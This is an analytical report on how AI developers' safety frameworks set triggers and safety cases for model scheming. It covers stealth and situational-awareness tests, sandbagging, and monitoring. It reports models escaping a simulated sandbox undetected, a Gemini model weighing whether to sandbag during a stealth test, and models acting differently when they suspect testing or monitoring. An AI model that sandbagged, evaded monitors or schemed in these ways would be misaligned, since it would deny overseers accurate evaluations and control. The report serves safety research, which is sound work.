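Google DeepMind answers the question about capability well, naming two abilities and defining each. Its framework does not specify a test or a threshold value for either, though the company has published tests of both elsewhere.

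### Google DeepMind's triggers for AI research

In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, misalignment risk may become severe when a model reaches either of two capability levels for AI research. Google DeepMind explained in version 3.0 why it links this capability to misalignment. A model that can speed up AI research may be better able to undermine human control, and companies may be tempted to deploy it more widely because it is useful, which increases the risk. Neither level mentions deception, so both are proxies for scheming.

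These triggers have become less exact over time. In May 2024, a model would reach the lower level if it could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, the example was doubling the pace of AI progress from its 2020 to 2024 rates. Since September 2025, the level has required only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure.

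The verb also changed. In the 2025 text, the model "can or has been used" to accelerate development, but from version 3.0 onwards it "has been used" to do so. Read strictly, the new wording means a company can confirm that the trigger has been reached only after the model has been in use internally for some time. That is late for a proxy meant to protect against sabotage of research, because the model would already have had opportunities for sabotage. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for these levels, which could give earlier notice.

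The higher level requires a model that could do the whole job of "any team of researchers at Google" working to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean that automating one team is enough, or that the model must be able to replace whichever team one picks. Under the first reading, a model would reach the trigger considerably earlier, since some teams do more routine work than others.

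### Anthropic's path from autonomy to AI research

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a trigger for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. According to the change log in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically bring stricter protections. Anthropic made the change because it had concluded that these abilities did not need the stricter standard at the level it had first considered.

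A model reached the checkpoint by completing on its own a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. To rule out its two thresholds for AI research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model was still below the checkpoint. This reasoning is sound for research, since a model that cannot do those tasks can hardly replace a researcher, but it is weaker for deception. Balesni and colleagues described a hypothetical agent for which neither inability argument worked. It could do tasks of six to eight hours, which is within the checkpoint's range but well short of what replacing a researcher would require.

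The 2024 revision also changed how Anthropic would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The original policy had specified tests in advance, including some for autonomy that Anthropic's page of policy updates calls "placeholder tasks" (Anthropic, 2026). From October 2024, staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. This resembles a "cannot rule out" standard in that doubt counts against the model, but it gives outsiders no score that would settle whether a threshold had been crossed.

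In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in the resources behind a model, counting better methods as well as more computing power.

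For the second of these Anthropic supplied a figure. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power for the largest models had grown about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms had added the equivalent of a further 2.8 times, and improvements after training another 3 times:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

At 35-fold growth a year, two years of growth in a single year would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threshold would be reached if the company observed or projected growth at that rate in the world's most capable model. This is the most precise trigger in any of Anthropic's policies, yet it measures the whole industry. A competitor with an enormous new data centre might push growth past the threshold even if no Anthropic model contributed.

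Neither definition mentions deception, but Anthropic used AI R&D-4 as its trigger for misalignment. If a model reached that threshold, the company would have to make a case about the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals". The May 2025 change log describes the danger more explicitly, as AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic still said it would refine the framework in future to address the risk that a model might subvert its operators' goals.

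The proxy was practical because Anthropic employs junior researchers and knows what they do, so its staff could compare a model with a familiar standard. The comparison is harder when a model does most of the job very well and a small part of it badly. Because the definition requires that the model "fully" automate the work, one persistent weakness could keep it below the threshold. Such a model might already write most of the code its overseers depend on, which would give it plenty of opportunity to tamper with that code.

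### Anthropic's trigger for sabotage

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with one more closely related to scheming, titled "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, the title had become "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the description was the same.

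The description requires that people rely heavily on the AI systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, and that the systems have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these conditions must make it "plausible" that the systems could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expected this to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Later it might apply to systems in government.

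Reliance and access are facts about the company, so the column is headed "Capability or usage threshold". The row therefore combines a direct trigger with one based on reliance and access. Anthropic could keep even a stealthy model below the threshold by giving the model little to do.

But Anthropic set no measure for "highly relied on". It could have chosen the share of its code that a model writes, the number of changes that no human reviews, or the number of safety tests that a model designs or marks. An auditor could check any of these. Without such a measure, two honest people could disagree about whether the company's reliance was high.

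"Moderate capacity" sets a deliberately low bar. The trigger can apply to a model that is not highly skilled at deception, even while simple monitoring still catches most of its attempts. If protections take time to build, it is better to set the bar too low than too high. However, Anthropic has not described what the low and high ends of the scale look like, so a company under pressure could keep calling a model's capacity "limited" for a long time.

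Anthropic's trigger requires only that the systems be able to commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so it does not depend on what the model actually intends. It applies equally to a model with hidden goals, one that a malicious employee has altered, and one that has gone wrong by accident in training. Evidence that a model behaves well therefore cannot keep it below the threshold, though it may matter a great deal to what Anthropic must show once the threshold is crossed.

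Anthropic's "plausible" is close to Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out", but the two conditions can apply in different cases. Calling sabotage plausible requires a believable account of how it could happen, while a gap in the tests is enough to say that nobody can rule it out. A new, poorly understood model that had done badly in a short test might therefore meet Google DeepMind's condition but not Anthropic's. But Anthropic's condition is harder to escape through good test results, because a route to disaster remains believable until someone shows what would block it.

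The row lists a capability, subterfuge, and conditions about use, but no measurement or value. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require strong arguments for safety, and accepts that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

A separate row covers automated research, for which Anthropic has repeatedly tried to set a numerical threshold. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. The two differ because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant faster progress.

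By July 2026 there were two ways to reach this threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

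The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. This prevents one unusually good year from setting off the trigger. It also means that models could do an enormous amount of the work without setting it off, which matters for scheming. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but models' contributions keep it at ninefold. Progress would not have doubled, and Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, because the trigger is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

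The choice is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor proxy for scheming, because opportunities for sabotage depend on how much work the models do, not on whether the total is accelerating. In practice, the sabotage row therefore has to cover scheming, and it contains no numbers.

### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force at the end of 2026.

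OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 divided risks into two groups. The "tracked" categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each had a high and a critical threshold. The "research" categories, which OpenAI thought needed more work before they could have thresholds, included sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

OpenAI's description of sandbagging covered a model that behaves so differently in tests and in real use that the tests are no longer valid. Its description of undermining safeguards included a model deceiving people, colluding with the models overseeing it, and gradually sabotaging safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in their code. Together, the two descriptions covered much of what this report calls scheming. Both also combined what a model can do with what it tends to do, so a model that was able but not inclined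 to do these things would not obviously fit either.

Neither category had a threshold, a required test or a value. OpenAI had described the problem in more detail than most of its competitors but had not made an if-then commitment about it. To track a category, OpenAI required, among other conditions, that it could measure the capability. Sandbagging fits that condition poorly because it consists of spoiling measurements, so a rule that admits only measurable risks will tend to exclude it.

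OpenAI's closest thing to a trigger was its category for self-improvement. A model would reach the high threshold if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. It would reach the critical threshold if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI could check the last criterion by timing the improvements, but like Google DeepMind's lower research level, it would confirm the capability only after the model had been improving its successors for some time.

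### xAI's number, and the frameworks without a trigger

xAI offered the only exact figure for dishonesty. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said that it would deploy a model only if the model's rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK was below one in two. MASK first finds out what a model gives as the truth when nothing is at stake. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages it to lie, and counts how often the model contradicts what it had said before. This separates lying from mere ignorance.

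The limit specifies a measurement and a value. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic sets such a limit for scheming. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether a model is within the limit, without having to interpret it. If a model faced 1,000 such questions, the limit would allow at most 499 lies.

The number measures a model's propensity to lie under pressure, not its ability to scheme. A model that lies in half of these situations may only be obedient, because many of them involve instructions or incentives to say something false. A scheming model that recognised the benchmark could answer truthfully every time and get a perfect score. The limit therefore cannot show when an inability argument has expired. It is also generous, because a model could lie in 49 percent of the situations and still be fit for release.

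Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It had none for scheming or automated research, so a model could become able to do either without reaching any threshold.

Amazon and Microsoft, which published theirs in the same month, each had a threshold that might serve as a proxy. Amazon's applied to models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Microsoft's covered advanced autonomy, including the ability to carry out AI research at an expert level. Neither company wrote a threshold for stealth, sandbagging or deception of its own staff. Amazon's stated concern was that automated research would speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. A company with only that concern could respond to reaching such a threshold by strengthening its defences against outsiders,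 without ever checking whether the model itself was hiding anything.

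## How a developer would know the trigger had been reached

The frameworks name abilities such as stealth but set no score for how much of them is enough, so a developer has to turn the wording into something it can measure. It usually starts with proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler than the real danger but should require the same abilities. The developer tries to get the model's best performance on these tasks, compares the result with an alert threshold set below the trigger to give early warning, and decides how long it can wait before testing again. A mistake at any step can lead the developer to believe that a model has not reached the trigger when it has.

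### Proxy tasks and best performance

A developer can learn more from a low score on a proxy task for AI research than from a high one, as with the biology questions of 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a person several hours, to measure progress towards the company's AI research triggers. Because the problems cover only a small part of a researcher's job, the company reasoned that a model was unlikely to speed up AI progress much while its score stayed low.

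The score was no longer low by February 2026, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports an average of 1.27 on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, the newer model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold for automating research. That may well be right, because beating a reference solution on a few well-defined problems is a long way from doing a research team's whole job. But the company can no longer rely on low scores, as its original reasoning did.

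Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model can fail a task within its abilities if it lacks the right tools, runs out of attempts or refuses. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind added software that made the model check its plan before each action and let it try again after a formatting error. On hacking challenges, the company allowed 75 attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The number of attempts matters a great deal when successes are rare. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only a 22 percent chance of failing all 75.

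Refusals can distort a score just as badly. In one experiment AISI reported in December 2026, testers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it actually carried out. The rate for earlier models was below 15 percent.

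Mythos 5.2 also refused in 64 percent of all its runs, and AISI left those out of the calculation. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have cut its success rate there from 45 percent to about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45), close to the older models' rates. Leaving refusals out is the right choice for a test of ability, since a model that refuses one prompt may accept another.

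Developers themselves doubt that they draw out these abilities fully. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) used three kinds of sabotage test to support the claim that the company's model was weak at deception on complex tasks, but added, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

For weapons and hacking, a developer can at least estimate how hard outsiders will try to draw out a model's abilities, then try as hard itself. For AI research, Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put in much more effort than it does, so it may also judge from its own progress in speeding up research. Neither approach fits scheming, because the model itself would have to make full use of the ability, and it might do so only when nobody was testing it.

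### Where to set the alert threshold

The alert threshold has to allow for everything that could raise a model's ability before the next test. Newer models will arrive in the meantime, and people will find better prompts and tools for the ones already in use. In the simplest case:

Alert threshold = trigger − expected gain before the next test − later gain from improvements in use

Suppose the trigger is a score of 60, models gain 12 points between one test and the next, and better prompts and tools add another 8. The alert threshold must then be 60 − 12 − 8 = 40. A model that scores 39 needs no alert because its successor should reach no more than 59, even with better prompts and tools, but the successor to a model that scores 41 could reach 61.

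If either the rate of progress or the time between tests doubles, models gain 24 points between tests and the threshold must fall to 60 − 24 − 8 = 28. A developer that left it at 40 could test a model at 39, see no need to act, and have a successor at 63 before the next test.

These figures are invented, but Google DeepMind uses the same logic and calls the gap a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the trigger. It tests on a fixed schedule and when it detects a significant jump in capability. Under its April 2026 framework, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

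If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the trigger and the risk is acceptable, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". Raising the threshold is sensible when the first estimate was too cautious, but it also means the company can respond without adding protections.

Recalibrating a threshold can change whether a model reaches it. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the trigger. A few months later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold, although the newer model did better on a set of biology questions. In between, the company had revised its framework in a way it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. It kept its safeguards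 in place as a precaution. Nobody could have followed the trend in capability by looking only at which models had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In October 2024, the company replaced that fixed figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test performance, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed. In the same revision, it lengthened one of its test intervals from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

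Both explanations are believable, but the changes work badly together. A longer interval calls for a larger buffer, yet Anthropic had just replaced its sixfold margin with an informal estimate. That also left outsiders much less to check, since they could have compared a sixfold margin with a model's training records.

### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most developed public attempt to show that a model cannot scheme is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. Their argument has two premises:

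1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument holds if a model lacks at least one of the two abilities, so it would still hold for a model that understood its situation perfectly but was bad at hiding what it did.

For the first premise, Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a model inside a company could do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people towards bad decisions. They then compared the model with a human employee. Companies already use code review and security monitoring, which are usually enough to prevent serious sabotage by staff. If the same "default" oversight works about as well on AI systems, only an exceptionally stealthy model could get past it.

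The second premise rests on 16 tests. Five measure stealth by giving the model an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, which it must complete without anyone noticing. In one, the model works as a personal assistant and has to make its user miss an important meeting. People attempted the stealth tasks too, and a model passes if it does better than the top half of them. The other 11 measure situational awareness, which is whether a model notices facts about its own set-up, such as a limit on the length of its answers, and acts on them without being told to.

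The researchers tested several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most capable model passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 awareness tests. Three of the awareness tests were each passed by at least one model, another two were solved occasionally, and the remaining six were never solved. In the stealth tests, models had some success at nudging a person towards the wrong hiring decision and at simple one-step tasks, but they did poorly when they had to plan several steps ahead.

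Phuong and colleagues said they would have to reassess the case as models improved and as real deployments departed from their assumptions about oversight. They limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's "immediate successors" within four months. They listed objections to their argument that they considered important, but expected the conclusion to hold for the near future.

Models often failed the awareness tests because they did not try to change their set-up, which the researchers attributed to a lack of situational awareness "or curiosity". A model that lacks curiosity may still have the ability being tested, and a different prompt or a little more training might bring it out. Because the failures partly reflect what the models tended to do, they are weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability, which is what the argument needs to show.

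### Later scores

Google DeepMind has repeated the tests on newer models.

| Model | Stealth | Situational awareness | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, May 2025 | 2 of 5 passed | 2 of 11 passed | Incapable of severe harm through scheming |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 of 4 passed | 3 of 11 passed | Neither instrumental reasoning level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Almost 100 percent success on three tests that no other model had solved consistently; uneven on the rest | Below the alert threshold |

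In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, had reached none of the levels in its framework, which by then included the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

Awareness rose sharply in the three months between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while stealth barely changed. Under the safety case, a model needs only "basic" awareness to cause severe harm, so the case now depends mostly on the stealth results. Those results come from only four or five tests, which Google DeepMind ran on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the released one.

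Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than its predecessors on several of the tests, and much worse on one that measures whether a model can work out a pattern of oversight. The score alone cannot show whether a more capable model did worse by chance, because the supporting software suits it less well, because it is less willing to take part, or because it is hiding its ability.

An outsider also cannot tell how close Gemini 3.1 Pro came to the alert threshold. The model card does not state the threshold, and it attributes the model's falling short to uneven results on the other tests. Uneven results are somewhat reassuring, because a model that often slips up while scheming will probably be caught. But a developer sets an alert threshold to get a warning before a model succeeds reliably, so requiring consistent success would delay that warning.

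These scores matter a lot because a developer may rely on them to judge whether a model's deception could cause severe harm. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that this might occasionally affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

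### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an assessment by six outside reviewers, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They applied a method that engineers use for safety-critical systems. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of a safety case's authors to look for confirmation.

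The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it, and graded the answer on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. The awareness tests received the same two grades. They gave no numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests were not independent.

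The drop from moderate to weak comes partly from what the tests leave out. Barrett and colleagues described a realistic internal deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. In their view, Google DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model itself. Stored memories and instructions can supply facts about the deployment that the model would otherwise have to discover. Supporting software can break a plan into steps that each look harmless. A deployed system might therefore be more aware and more stealthy than the model that was tested. If so, the allowance of 8 points for improvements in use in the worked example above would be too small.

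The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's first premise, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, with two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, so causing the harm didn't require exceptional stealth.

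The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of that. Both events were accidents, and sabotage takes more skill because a saboteur has to make a harmful change look like an honest one and may have to do so again if the first attempt fails. Even so, the examples show that one bad change can get through ordinary review and do enormous damage, which casts doubt on the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

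This objection also affects what kind of argument Google DeepMind was making. The reviewers noted early on that it was presented as an inability argument but read in places like a control argument. If a model is harmless only because code review and security monitoring would catch it, the case depends on those safeguards as well as on the model's weakness. The reviewers added that a model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. The paper did not describe the oversight in any detail, or specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

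The most useful criticism for an if-then commitment concerns when the case expires. Developers want many of the abilities that would defeat the case, so Barrett and colleagues asked for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case's four-month limit did not do this, because it was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They suggested stating the model version, deployment setting and capability thresholds for which the case holds, and reassessing it after a jump in capability or a change in how people use the model.

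For illustration, a developer might state in such a sub-argument that the safety case lapses as soon as a model passes three of the five stealth tests, or as soon as the company lets it change security software without human review. The safety case would then contain its own trigger. Without such a condition, Google DeepMind could learn that Gemini 3.1 Pro had mastered three new awareness tests and still have no rule for deciding whether the old argument held.

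Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. It could reasonably object that the reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, even though they could not establish whether the company had used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research. The reviewers also praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

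### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Barrett and colleagues' remaining objection was that Google DeepMind had not proved the models were trying. A rough calculation can estimate how much the possibility of sandbagging weakens a negative result.

Suppose that before testing, a developer is 80 percent confident that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 95 percent of the time, and a model with it fails 10 percent of the time when it tries to pass. If the model fails, the developer can be about 97 percent confident that it lacks the ability. Now suppose that a capable model would fail on purpose half the time. It would then fail 55 percent of the time overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the same result would leave the developer only about 87 percent confident, with the chance that the model has the ability about five times as high as before. If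 a capable model would always fail on purpose, failing the test would be no evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro by running automated checks in every risk area and reading transcripts from the research and misalignment tests. It found no examples, but in a number of transcripts the model clearly knew it was in an artificial environment. In an easier version of one awareness test, the model wrote that its task was "likely a test" of its ability to change its own constraints. In a stealth test, after two warnings, it considered whether to "sandbag" by finishing only its permitted work, then decided to carry on with the secret task.

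Gemini 3 Pro failed eight of the 11 situational awareness tests, but it sometimes commented on how artificial its surroundings were. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with its low score, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness. The tests probably measure something narrower, which is whether a model will notice and change particular features of its set-up. A model could be poor at that and still recognise when it is being tested and behave better as a result.

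Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. In one of its pre-release tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网. A model that suspects an alignment evaluation can pass it by behaving well, but to sandbag a capability test it would also need a reason to hide its ability and enough skill to fail convincingly. At the end of 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag only when testers prompted them to. But Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes no guarantees about misaligned models, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

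A model that suspects it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gave three Gemini models coding tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage. In one, a model reviewed software changes that included an upgrade to a scheming detector, which a misaligned model would have had a motive to weaken. A reader's comment on the paper summarises two of the findings. Some models that recognised the test behaved more safely, while others concluded that it was a test of their deception skills and that they ought to pass it. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions also reduced sabotage. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to the score, because it doesn't know whether awareness raised or lowered the score.

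Reading transcripts helps only as long as models write down their reasons, and that safeguard is weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight, including audits before deployment, could become less reliable.

Frequent testing partly solves this problem. A model cannot sandbag convincingly until it has some awareness and stealth, so if these abilities grow gradually, its scores should rise with its true ability for a while before it can hide that ability. The developer needs to see a score that reaches the alert threshold during that period. In the worked example, suppose that models can sandbag convincingly once their true ability reaches 45 points. If ability rises by 12 points between tests, the last accurate score could be as low as 33, so the threshold must be 33 or lower. If the developer keeps it at 40, a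 model that accurately scores 39 could be followed by one with a true ability of 51 that deliberately scores 39 again.

A developer cannot tell from ordinary scores when models have become able to underperform deliberately without being detected. It could test for this by telling some models to underperform and checking whether auditors who don't know which ones were told can identify them. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a related exercise, an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Once instructed models regularly fool the auditors, a developer has little reason to trust a low score from any model of similar ability.

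## The evidence and protections that must replace inability

Once low test scores no longer show that a model is incapable, its developer needs another reason to call it safe. The fourth and fifth questions above are whether a commitment names that evidence and what happens if it is missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies for severe risks in general set conditions for halting development and deployment when protections are insufficient. Their commitments on scheming are looser. Google DeepMind named a specific protection in 2025 and a year later made it one option among several. Anthropic now presents its most demanding standard as a recommendation to the whole industry. OpenAI has begun to ask for a safety case before each large training run, whatever the model can do.

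### Google DeepMind's response

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set automated monitoring as the response to Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. A separate system would read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and look for signs that the model was using its abilities against its overseers. Google DeepMind intended this for high-stakes deployments in which a model might seriously undermine human control. For Level 2, the table of protections contained only "Future work" and a sentence saying that research was under way.

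The two levels rested on two successive safety cases. In the first, the developer argues that the model is below Level 1 and so cannot substantially undermine human control. In the second, the developer argues that monitoring will catch malicious behaviour, and supports this with a "control evaluation", in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument holds. Good behaviour by the model could not make up for a failed argument, because the developer had to show that the risk was low "even if the model were trying" to undermine control. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stated as clearly which argument should follow inability and what would invalidate that argument.

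Google DeepMind's commitment was tentative. The company wrote that monitoring "may be applied", set no pass mark for the control evaluation, and warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. It might pause deployment or development if available protections were insufficient, but it did not promise to. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, the company said it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term if models became much better at this kind of reasoning.

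Version 3.1 calls for a different response when a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind will periodically assess the residual risk, the risk that remains after its protections, but it sets no interval between assessments. The assessment may consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how good the company's defences are. If the risk from internal use would be unacceptable without further safeguards, the company will add them, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. It may wait until a model reaches the level before choosing specific protections, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate.

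In some respects the new response is broader and firmer. The list of possible safeguards now includes auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can access. The policy also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before these uses or an external release can go ahead. Version 2.0 required such a review before deployment only for misuse, with the expectation that deception would be treated similarly later.

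The evidence, however, has become weaker. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the tracked level either by showing that its safeguards work or by judging that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. A very stealthy model with no effective monitor could therefore pass if the company was confident enough that it would behave well. Balesni and colleagues had allowed evidence about alignment only as support for other arguments, and such evidence has since become harder to trust because some models often suspect they are being tested.

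Google DeepMind could reply that the tracked level concerns significant rather than severe harm, and that a model still needs a full safety case once it reaches one of the levels for AI research. But stealth alone would not bring a model to those levels, and the company does not have to find the residual risk acceptable before it develops the model further. Version 2.0 at least mentioned a pause in development, but version 3.1 does not.

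### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden of proof on the company once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to the policy text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on LessWrong, Anthropic then had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

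The requirement did not define "acceptable", but without a case Anthropic clearly could not train or deploy a model. According to the change log for its October 2024 revision, Anthropic was still committed not to do either without adequate safeguards.

Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to every developer. The company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations by itself while competitors may ignore them. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard but does not guarantee it.

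Under the recommendation, the case for safety may be fairly simple when the risk first becomes plausible, and may "rely heavily on capability limitations". A developer that reaches the trigger can therefore still argue that its model is not capable enough, but must now write that argument down and defend it.

That is reasonable at first, because Anthropic set the trigger low, at a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge, and a model with that capacity may still be too clumsy to do lasting damage. The policy calls for other evidence "as risk becomes harder to rule out", but it doesn't define the point after the trigger at which capability limitations stop being enough and the inability argument expires.

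Later cases will likely combine several kinds of evidence. A developer might divide up its systems and review code so that models have few chances for sabotage, monitor and restrict its models' behaviour, and present evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage users. It might also use tests to show that a model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. This narrower inability argument will not cover every case. If a model copied its own weights to servers outside the company, staff might notice within the hour and still be unable to recover every copy.

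For models that automate AI research, Anthropic asks for similar measures "to a greater degree", but its repeated list leaves out the tests of inability. It does not explain the omission, but it warns that such models might be very good at deception and might produce much of the research behind the risk assessment. The developer should then follow very high standards of evidence and consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence. If the omission is deliberate, Anthropic's policy no longer accepts inability as a reason for calling these models safe.

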